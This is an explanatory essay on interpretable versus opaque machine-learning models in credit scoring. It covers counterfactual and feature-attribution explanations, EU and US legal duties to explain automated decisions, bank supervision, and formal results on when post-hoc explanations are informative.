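# Interpretability for regulation, fairness and robustness in machine learning

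## What interpretability means and the three arguments for it

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a machine learning model arrives at its output. Such a model is a formula or program that a computer fits to past examples, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them, and then applies to new cases. Banks use these models to decide on credit, courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, and hospitals use them to read scans. Some models are short enough to write on an index card, but others contain millions of numbers, and nobody, including the engineers who built them, can follow how those numbers combine.

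People who want more investment in interpretable models usually argue that the law entitles people to explanations, that discrimination is hard to see in a model nobody can read, and that a model people understand is easier to make reliable. All three arguments depend on words ("interpretable", "fair", "robust") that different authors use to mean different things, and an example small enough to check by hand helps to clarify them.

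### A lender's score

Suppose a lender computes

score = 20 + 3 × (years in current job) − 15 × (missed payments)

and approves anyone who reaches 30. An applicant with 4 years in the job and 1 missed payment scores 20 + 12 − 15 = 17, and the lender refuses.

This is an *interpretable model*, one built so that a person can follow how its inputs produce its output. The same sum that produced the refusal also explains it. Four years in the job added 12 points, the missed payment took away 15, and the total fell 13 points short.

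The applicant can also work out what would have changed the decision. Without the missed payment, the score would have been 32, which is enough for approval. Having 8 years and 4 months in the job would also have been enough, even with the missed payment. Each of these is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people such statements after every automated decision. They point out that several counterfactuals usually exist and that the smallest change may not be the most helpful one. Here, the first explanation is useless as advice because nobody can undo a missed payment.

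For a model too complicated for algebra, a computer can search for the counterfactual. The method of Wachter and colleagues leaves the model *f* as it is and looks for an altered input *x′* that makes

λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

as small as possible. Here *x* is the real applicant, *y′* is the score the applicant wanted and *d* measures how far the altered applicant is from the real one. The search raises the weight λ until the altered score is close enough to the target. Much depends on *d*. Counted in raw units, removing one missed payment is a smaller change than adding four and a third years. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people. If the typical variation is 5 years for job tenure and 1 for missed payments, the extra years come to 0.87 and the missed payment to 1, so waiting becomes the "closest" way to a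 loan.

Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a large neural network. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a nonlinear function (for instance, turning negative sums into zero) and passes the result on. Many units combine the missed payment with income, age of accounts and other details, and later layers combine those results again. No single number in the network corresponds to the −15, because the effect of a missed payment now depends on all the applicant's other details. The lender could print every weight and still be unable to explain its decision. The network is therefore an *opaque model*, meaning one whose computation a person cannot follow even with full access to it. Secrecy is a separate problem, which publishing the formula would solve. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for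 High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" both for functions too complicated to comprehend and for proprietary ones.

The lender can still offer a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces after training. Many of these are *feature attributions*, which give each input a share of the credit for one output. The best-known methods are SHAP and LIME. As Cresswell (2025) describes it in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, LIME fits a small linear formula to the network's behaviour near one applicant and reports that formula's weights. The report might look just like the lender's old score, but it only approximates the network near this applicant and may be badly wrong about another.

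Even for the simple score, a feature's contribution can only be measured relative to a starting point. Job tenure raised our applicant's score by 12 points relative to zero years and a clean record, but lowered it by 6 relative to someone with 6 years and a clean record, who scores 38. Both statements are correct, and an applicant who hears only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

### Doubts about the word

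Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a system interpretable when someone can explain or present it in words that people understand. This definition covers both the lender's score and a network with LIME attached, which is the source of much of the confusion. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already complained that researchers call models interpretable without saying what they mean. He separated transparency (how the model works) from post-hoc explanation (what else we can learn from it). His strict test for transparency was that a person should be able to take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time.

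The lender's score passes this test, but a linear score with 600 inputs does not, although it uses the same kind of formula. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable by nature. A deep enough tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also warns about reading single weights, because the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or weak immunity. Similarly, the applicant can learn from the −15 exactly how the lender's model treats a missed payment, but much less about how missed payments relate to actual repayment.

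Rudin grants that interpretability has no all-purpose definition, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a domain-specific one: an interpretable model obeys constraints, chosen for the field, that make it easier for people to understand. For a table of loan data, that usually means using few inputs. That constraint doesn't work for photographs, because people would learn nothing from a classifier that looked at only five pixels. This seems the right way to use the word, but it means that a finding about short scoring rules may not apply to a network built to compare parts of images, even if both are called "interpretable".

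### Why a test score might not be enough

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for explanation arises when people cannot fully specify what they want from a model. A lender that cares only about predicting repayment can measure how often its model is right. But nobody can list every way in which a credit model might come to discriminate, or every situation in which a self-driving car might fail. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this incompleteness from ordinary uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it. They cannot quantify what is missing from an incomplete goal, so people instead examine the model's reasons and judge whether they are sound.

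Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt some systems from the need for interpretability: those whose mistakes have no serious consequences, and those that have been validated well enough through long use, such as systems that sort mail by postal code. They also note that researchers on fairness and privacy have turned some of their goals into formal criteria and made rapid progress without interpretability. When a goal can be stated formally, measuring whether a system meets it may work better than interpreting the model.

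### The argument from regulation

One argument starts from the premise that people have a right to know the reasons for important automated decisions about them. The law increasingly recognizes this right. Article 86(1) of the EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), provides for "clear and meaningful explanations" in certain cases. The argument also assumes that a reason is worth having only if the model actually used it, and that only an interpretable model can guarantee this. If these premises hold, institutions should use interpretable models for such decisions, and someone should fund making those models good enough. *Transparent AI* (2025) states the conclusion strongly, treating interpretability as a fundamental requirement of ethical use and not just a technical preference.

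Most of the dispute is over the premise about guarantees, which comes from Rudin. She argues that if an explanation matched an opaque model everywhere, it would be equivalent to the model and could replace it, so every simpler explanation is wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the person who receives it cannot tell which cases those are. An explanation can also match a model's outputs but be based on the wrong inputs. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race, an explanation could match its predictions fairly well with the rule that the model predicts a person will be arrested "because they are black", even though the model never uses race.

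This is a strong objection to explanations presented as descriptions of the whole model, but a weaker one to explanations with a narrower scope. A counterfactual describes only how one stated change would have altered the answer for one applicant, and the lender can check it by running the model again. Wachter and colleagues argue that people mainly need to understand a decision, contest it or act on it, and that none of this requires knowing the model's internal logic. Rudin replies that the useful counterfactual is the one the applicant can most easily carry out, and that the lender does not know whether this person would find it easier to pay off debt or to get a better-paid job.

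Rudin also bases her case on the stakes. A company can profit from a complicated risk score even when a mistyped entry keeps a prisoner in jail for extra years. She therefore suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require sellers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Either rule would make little difference unless simple, accurate models often exist, which Rudin thinks is likely.

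### The argument from fairness

In the simplest sense, a model is unfair between groups when its outcomes or error rates differ between them. For example, a lender's outcomes differ if it approves 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from another. Its error rates differ if it refuses 10% of the people who would have repaid in the first group and 25% in the second. Such differences are not necessarily unjust or illegal.

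The fairness argument is that interpretable models should lead to fairer decisions, because accuracy figures do not reveal discrimination, while people who can read a model can see which factors count for or against someone and correct what they see. Lipton reports the underlying worry that conventional measures offer little assurance that a model predicting re-arrest does not discriminate by race. Rudin claims that bias is easier to detect and debate in an interpretable model.

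Anyone can verify that the lender's formula does not mention ethnicity. But suppose the typical applicant in one group has 5 years in the job and in another group 3, perhaps because employers were slow to hire from the second. With clean records, the first scores 35 and gets the loan, while the second scores 29 and is refused. Years in the job is then a *proxy*, an input that carries information about a protected attribute without naming it. A reader can see the "3 ×" in the formula, but needs data on the two groups to learn how it affects them. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, makes the same objection, that knowing exactly how a model handles innocent-looking inputs is not enough to certify that it is fair. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistics to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single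 decisions.

I don't think this defeats the argument, because a readable formula makes it much easier to find the term responsible for a gap once statistics have revealed it.

### Three kinds of robustness

"Robust" has an even looser meaning. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) uses it to mean general sturdiness in new conditions and notes several narrower technical meanings, three of which matter for the debate about interpretability.

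*Adversarial robustness* means keeping the right output when an attacker makes small, deliberately chosen changes to the input. In Cresswell's formal version, the attacker searches all inputs within a distance ε of the original for the one on which the model does worst. Wachter and colleagues observe that one also finds a counterfactual by looking for the smallest change that flips an answer. The results look different because attacks on image classifiers tend to spread tiny changes over many pixels, whereas a helpful counterfactual changes one or two things that a person can name.

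*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Our lender might fit its score during a boom, and a recession might later close the factories with the longest-serving staff. Years in the job would then predict repayment poorly, even though the original fit was sound.

A *shortcut* is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not where people use the model. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that recognises cows by the grass around them and fails on a cow at the beach. They also trained a network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the shapes moved, because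 it had learned their positions. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all separate the original pictures, so no test on similar pictures can show which rule a model has learned. A change in the data can expose a shortcut, but a change such as a recession can also cause errors in a model that has none.

The robustness argument starts from the fact that ordinary test scores cannot distinguish a model that has learned the intended rule from one that has learned a shortcut. A person who can read the model can tell the difference and repair the model before it does harm, so interpretable models should end up more reliable. Rudin cites a network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which indicates the type of machine rather than the state of the lungs. With an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", she writes, the problem would never have gone unnoticed.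 But if post-hoc explanations would also have caught the fault, the example supports inspecting models in general and does little to support interpretable models in particular.

The argument is weakest for attacks, because people can use an interpretable model's formula to game it. An applicant with 3 years in the job and a clean record scores 29, and can see from the formula that claiming to have started four months earlier will secure the loan. Lipton notes that the credit-scoring company FICO chose logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, partly for its interpretability, and that borrowers raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending no more than before. Rudin answers that a score people can game was probably badly designed, since whatever raises it should also make the borrower more likely to repay.

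### Repairing a model and failing less

People use the robustness argument to make two different claims. The first is that inspecting a model helps people improve it. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) list three ways it might: finding the root cause of bad behaviour, detecting faulty mechanisms behind acceptable outputs, and predicting problems before they occur. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that standard tests of deep networks detect failures but cannot explain where they come from, and that some failures, such as bias and vulnerability to attack, persist as models grow. They concede that much interpretability research has had little practical effect so far, and want the field to judge its work by the decisions it makes possible.

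The other claim is that an interpretable model fails less even if nobody inspects it. Leblanc's paper contains both positions. It says that interpretability "yields clarity, not a guarantee" of reliability or robustness, but also that simpler models tend to resist adversarial attacks better. Rudin and colleagues write that interpretability "often begets accuracy", but they attribute this to people noticing problems in the data, fixing them and retraining the model, so their argument supports the claim about repair rather than this stronger one.

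The two claims require different experiments. To test the claim about repair, researchers would give people a faulty model, let some of them inspect it, and compare the versions they return. To test the stronger claim, they would train an interpretable model and an opaque one on the same data, then expose both to the same attacks, shifts and shortcuts without repairing either one.

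## What laws and courts require to be explained

In the European Union and the United States, a lender that uses a model to refuse someone credit generally has to explain the refusal. The European duty comes mainly from data protection law, and the American one from a 1974 statute against discrimination in lending. Neither law requires lenders to use a particular type of model. Whether a lender can comply while using an opaque model depends on who has to explain, to whom, and how closely the explanation has to match what the model did.

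### The dispute over a right to explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law and has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 protects people from decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to state their view, contest the result and have a human step in.

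Article 15(1)(h) also gives people the right to obtain from the company, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decision, along with its significance and likely consequences for them.

Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, in the preamble, and recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, nevertheless expected the GDPR to create such a right in effect. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished a general description of how a system works from an account of why it reached a particular decision. They concluded that "the logic involved" could only mean the general description,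 because Articles 13 and 14 use the same phrase for information that companies must give people when collecting their data, before any decision exists.

If the lender with the simple score gave only a general description, it would tell applicants that it considers job tenure and missed payments. If it explained the decision, it would tell the applicant with 4 years of tenure and 1 missed payment that the score was 17 and that the missed payment took away 15 points. If that missed payment belongs to someone with a similar name, the applicant would then know that correcting the record will secure the loan. Selbst and Powles (2017) similarly argued in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

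### A score can be a decision

If the bank's refusal were the only step that counted as a decision, the credit agency that calculated the score would not have to explain its logic to anyone.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that producing a score is already an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that banks refused loans to consumers with an insufficient score in almost all cases.

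The judges worried about a gap in protection if the agency were treated as having made no decision. The applicant could not then demand the agency's logic from it, and the bank generally does not have that logic to supply. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the company that knows the model. It also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an agency needs one of the three exceptions even if nobody complains. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. The ruling leaves open how it applies to a lender that treats a score as one consideration among many.

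### The ten-euro phone contract

The question of what the explanation must contain arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it showed her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

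An Austrian court decided in 2019 that this was not enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, then found that the agency had met its obligations, although it had told CK nothing more. She went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's list contained

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
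- the mathematical formula for the score;
- the value that CK received on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check the information.

This reads like a scorecard, in which each input falls into a band and each band earns a fixed number of points. If so, the model may have been about as easy to read as the lender's formula. CK's problem was that the agency kept the model secret and gave her an account that contradicted the outcome, which an agency can do even when its model is interpretable.

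In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. The Court relied on recital 71 and on the purpose of the right, since people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. The ruling largely settles the early dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles.

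The Court held that a company cannot comply by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. Nor does a model's complexity excuse the company from explaining it. A lender that uses a neural network therefore cannot comply by sending the applicant its weights, or excuse itself by saying that nobody understands them. A lender using a linear score with 600 inputs would have much the same problem, while the lender with two inputs would only have to put its arithmetic into words.

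For profiling like that in CK's case, the Court suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed, which a lender can produce for a neural network as well as for a simple score.

It is less clear that a feature attribution would be enough. LIME's weights come from an approximate formula that the lender did not use to decide, so they may not count as the principles "actually applied". The Court did not discuss such methods. It only suggested counterfactuals to the national court, so lenders cannot be sure that a single one will always be enough. If a counterfactual changes one input out of fifty, the applicant still does not know how the other forty-nine affected the decision.

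The Court found an Austrian rule incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied people access to information whenever disclosure would reveal a business secret. A company that wants to protect such information must now give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The applicant may therefore receive a short explanation while an expert examines the model behind it. The expert can compare an explanation of a scorecard with its formula, but has to test an explanation of a neural network by running the model on many altered inputs, which takes more work and never covers every case.

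### New duties for lenders in Europe

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet sold scores to other companies. Lenders have a separate duty under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) on consumer credit, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask for human intervention whenever the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this provision does not require the decision to be based "solely" on automated processing. The consumer can obtain "a clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, and can state a view and request a review.

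The creditor must give this explanation even if the score came from an agency. But as the Court noted in OQ's case, banks generally do not know the logic behind the scores they buy. They will have to get that information from the agencies. An agency with an opaque model can give them only whatever explanation its own tools produce.

The directive also limits what information a lender may use. According to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by the Austrian social ministry, the assessment must rest on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. The lender may not use sensitive categories of data, such as health data, or information from social networks. A supervisor can check most of this from a list of inputs, without understanding how the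 model combines them.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, hiring, exam grading and decisions on public benefits. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system, from the *deployer*, which uses it.

| Article | Duty | Start date for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider makes the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, and supplies instructions | 2 December 2027 |
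| 14 | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it and override its output | 2 December 2027 |
| 26(11) | The deployer tells people that it uses the system in decisions about them | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | The deployer explains to an affected person the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |

Articles 13 and 14 do not require a model that a person can follow from input to output. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities for explaining its output. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools and methods. It would be hard to read this as a ban on post-hoc explanations. The audience for these explanations also differs from the one in CK's case. A bank's credit officers can learn to read a chart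 of feature attributions, but the chart would probably mean little to a refused customer.

All four duties were to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, Articles 13 and 14 start even later, on 2 August 2028. Article 86 kept its date because it is in a different chapter of the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the amendment as a targeted intervention that did not change the Act's core obligations.

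People have had the right in Article 86 since August, but it may apply to almost nobody yet. The Omnibus rewrote Article 111(2), which exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the new start date of 2 December 2027, unless the design changes significantly from that date on. The Act's term "operator" includes deployers, such as lenders that use credit-scoring systems. Read literally, Article 111(2) frees today's lenders from Article 86 until they adopt a new system or a significantly redesigned one after that date. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a law firm's guide, describes the exemption in similar terms for high-risk obligations generally. A court might interpret it more narrowly, since the preamble to the Omnibus presents the grace period mainly as relief for providers. The right is also hard to use in practice because, until Article 26(11)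 applies, the Act does not oblige anyone to tell people that a high-risk system was used in the decision.

Wendehorst and Dorffner see Article 86 as deliberately broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it applies even when a person makes the final decision. It would cover a hiring decision by a recruiter who mostly follows a system's ranking. They think the SCHUFA ruling removed much of the original need for Article 86 by extending the GDPR to scores that others rely on. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Refused borrowers will therefore usually depend on the GDPR and the consumer credit directive, and Article 86 will matter more to rejected job applicants and others whose cases a person decided with a system's help.

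### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to a statement of reasons when a creditor refuses them credit or takes certain other adverse actions. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons. A lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards.

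The duty covers both human judgement and scoring systems, and it requires less than the European right. The lender does not have to describe its procedure. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is enough. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

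Even with an interpretable model such as the simple score, the principal reason depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Points lost through shorter employment | Points lost through the missed payment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years, no missed payments | 50 | 18 | 15 | Short employment |
| 6 years, no missed payments | 38 | 6 | 15 | Missed payment |

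The applicant scores 17 in both rows, and the losses add up exactly to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference applicant's, which is 33 points in the first row and 21 in the second. If the reference applicant has *r* years in the job, the applicant loses 3 × (*r* − 4) points for short employment. This is more than the loss for the missed payment when *r* exceeds 9.

The commentary permits this kind of variation. A creditor may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or of all applicants. It may also use another method with substantially similar results. Suppose the people just above the pass mark average 6 years in the job, all applicants average 10, and hardly anyone in either group has missed a payment. The creditor could then give either factor as the main reason and comply.

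The choice of reference group does little harm when a model has two inputs, because the letter would list both reasons, but with thirty inputs and room for four reasons, it determines which reasons the applicant sees. An applicant who reads only about short employment may wait a few years before applying again, while one who reads about a missed payment may check the record and find a mistake. The lender could solve most of the problem by naming its reference group, but the rule does not require that.

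Opaque models have this difficulty too, and their inputs can also interact. For an additive formula and a single reference applicant, SHAP gives exactly the point losses in the table. But in a neural network, a missed payment may matter more for someone who has recently changed jobs, and the lender then also needs a rule for dividing the joint effect between the two inputs. A counterfactual needs a measure of which change is smallest, but no reference applicant.

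In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, took the view that creditors may not use an algorithm so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. It acknowledged that some lenders use post-hoc explanations, but said they must be able to validate these approximations and warned that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. In a second circular in 2023, it added that lenders cannot just tick the closest reason on the agency's sample form. For instance, if a model penalised someone for particular purchases, "purchasing history" might not be specific enough.

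These circulars set out the agency's interpretation of the law, which is easier for an administration to abandon than the statute is to change. But the duty to give reasons does not come from the circulars, and it is not among the changes to Regulation B that the CFPB published on 22 April 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes: the end of the "effects test", a narrower ban on discouraging applicants, and new limits on credit programmes for particular groups.

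### When unequal effects stop being illegal

The end of the effects test, also known as *disparate impact*, matters for the fairness argument. Under this test, a neutral practice could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical analysis by a consumer law centre, traces the old wording back to 1977. The CFPB's new rule, in effect since 21 July 2026, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for this kind of liability. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

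In the earlier example, two groups score 35 and 29 points, on either side of the lender's pass mark, because their job tenure differs. Under the old test, a regulator could have asked the lender to justify counting job tenure. Now the CFPB would look for evidence that the lender meant to exclude the second group. Reading the model helps less when the legal question is about intent. The formula would show any term for ethnicity, but not why the lender chose the "3 ×".

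Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that, despite the change, the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over residential mortgages, and some state laws still allow them for other credit. The effect is therefore largest for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's interpretation.

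European lawmakers have made it easier to measure such gaps. The Digital Omnibus added Article 4a to the AI Act, which lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. Previously, the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The lender could use this permission to find the difference between 35 and 29 points, whichever kind of model it has. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the new article allows companies to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk and does not require them to.

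### What bank supervisors ask for

Financial supervisors want explanations because they worry that a bank may lose money or misjudge its risks if it relies on a model it does not understand. Their rules therefore concern what a bank can show its own managers, auditors and examiners.

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk that shaped practice well beyond the United States. The agencies asked banks to examine whether a model's design is conceptually sound, monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with outcomes. They also asked banks to have people with enough expertise and independence challenge the model. Comparing predictions with outcomes works equally well for a scorecard and a neural network, but judging whether the design is sound is harder when nobody can say what the model has learned.

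*Managing Explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) is a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which advises financial supervisors worldwide. It says that most existing guidelines on model risk do not mention explainability directly, but that a bank would struggle to meet their requirements for documentation, validation and independent review without it. The paper warns that explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable, but suggests that supervisors accept less explainability in return for better performance, provided that the bank assesses the risks and adds safeguards. Where a model determines how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could limit it to certain types of exposure or set a minimum for its results.

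Canada's banking supervisor takes a similar approach in its guideline E-23, finalised in September 2025 and effective from 1 May 2027. The guideline explicitly covers machine learning and applies to each model from design to retirement. Institutions must scrutinise riskier models more closely. Opaque models are therefore permissible, but they can require more oversight.

### Do these duties favour interpretable models?

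Supporters of interpretable models can point out that European and American law both require accurate explanations. European companies must explain the principles "actually applied", and American creditors must name the factors they actually considered. A lender that uses a short formula can meet both requirements by reading the explanation off its own calculation. A lender that uses an opaque model has to buy or build an explanation method, show that it is accurate for the applicant in question and defend it if a court appoints an expert. Mathematicians have also proved that some popular explanations can be uninformative even when computed correctly. A cautious lender might well choose the formula even if a network would be slightly more accurate.

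In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements for explanations from several areas of European and German law, including data protection and product liability. They found that each area requires different properties. For example, an explanation that helps an engineer find a defect may be of no use to a customer who wants to contest a refusal. They also found that current methods do not fully provide these properties, and fall short mainly on whether an explanation is correct and how confident anyone can be in it.

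The opposing interpretation starts from what companies must produce under these rules: reasons for the person affected, tests for the supervisor, and records for both. Companies can produce all of these to some degree with opaque models. The Court of Justice suggested a form of explanation that doesn't require examining the model's internals, and the AI Act allows for separate interpretation tools. Interpretable models also guarantee less than their supporters imply. Dun & Bradstreet's troubles had more to do with secrecy than with complexity, and a lender with a two-line formula can still choose which of two main reasons to give.

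The second interpretation describes current law more convincingly. No provision discussed here prohibits a model because people cannot follow its computation. The CFPB's 2022 circular came closest, but it applied only where a lender could not give accurate reasons. The argument for interpretable models is stronger as a prediction about compliance costs, which depend on how strictly courts read "actually applied". If a tested counterfactual is enough, a lender can comply cheaply using almost any model. If applicants are entitled to learn how their data combined to produce the result, a lender using a neural network will have to rely on approximations that its opponents can challenge.

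Rudin proposes banning black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists, which would go further than any of these laws. Under such a ban, parties in court would argue about the accuracy of the alternative models rather than the quality of an explanation.

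## What can be proved about explanations and simple models

A lender with an opaque model can comply with much of current law if its explanations are accurate. Mathematics can help answer how much anyone can conclude from an accurate explanation, whether a simple model that needs no separate explanation could do the same job, and what disadvantages the simple model would have for the people it scores.

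### When an explanation rules nothing out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines what a person learns from the explanation of one decision, beyond the decision itself. The analysis starts with the set of all functions that the model could be, given what the person already knows about it. For example, a loan applicant might know only that the lender uses some decision tree. The applicant's score rules out every function that would have given a different score. The explanation then rules out every remaining function that would have produced a different explanation.

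To see whether this second elimination matters, we can draw a random sample of other applicants and list every pattern of scores that the surviving functions could give them. The explanation is *informative* if there is a positive probability that it shortens this list. This is a low standard, because an explanation that restricts the model only in one tiny region meets it, as long as some applicants might fall there.

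Suppose a lender's score depends only on years in the job. An applicant with 4 years scores 17, and the lender explains that at 4 years the score rises by 3 points per year. This is a *gradient explanation*, and LIME's weights are a variant of it. If the applicant knows that the score is a straight line, they can work out the whole formula, 17 + 3(*x* − 4), and find that the score reaches the pass mark of 30 at 8 years and 4 months.

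If the score could be any differentiable function, however, it could also be

*f*(*x*) = 17 + 3(*x* − 4)(1 − ((*x* − 4)/0.01)²)²

when *x* is within 0.01 years of 4, and exactly 17 everywhere else. The slope at 4 years is 3, so the explanation is correct. But the score never moves more than 0.01 points away from 17, and the lender would refuse someone with 30 years in the job. All of the "3 points per year" happens within a wiggle about a week wide.

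The general proof uses the same trick. Adding a narrow wiggle at 4 years can give any function that awards this applicant 17 points whatever slope the lender reported. For any finite sample of other applicants, a narrow enough wiggle leaves all their scores unchanged. The explanation therefore rules out none of the possible patterns.

The applicant needs a limit on how quickly the slope can change. If the slope can change by at most 0.5 for each additional year, someone with 6 years must score between 22 and 24, which rules out the flat function above. Limiting the slope itself doesn't help, because that function is never steeper than 3 points per year.

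Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other popular methods. One is the *anchor*, which gives a rule, such as "applicants with under 5 years in the job and a missed payment are refused", and the share of matching cases for which the rule holds.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions whose slope is limited and changes at a limited rate |
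| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | Decision trees of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Closest counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

Shallow trees are different because they have few leaves. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight, so it can give at most eight different scores. Once it has to match eight applicants with different scores, it has no spare leaf for producing an arbitrary explanation for a ninth.

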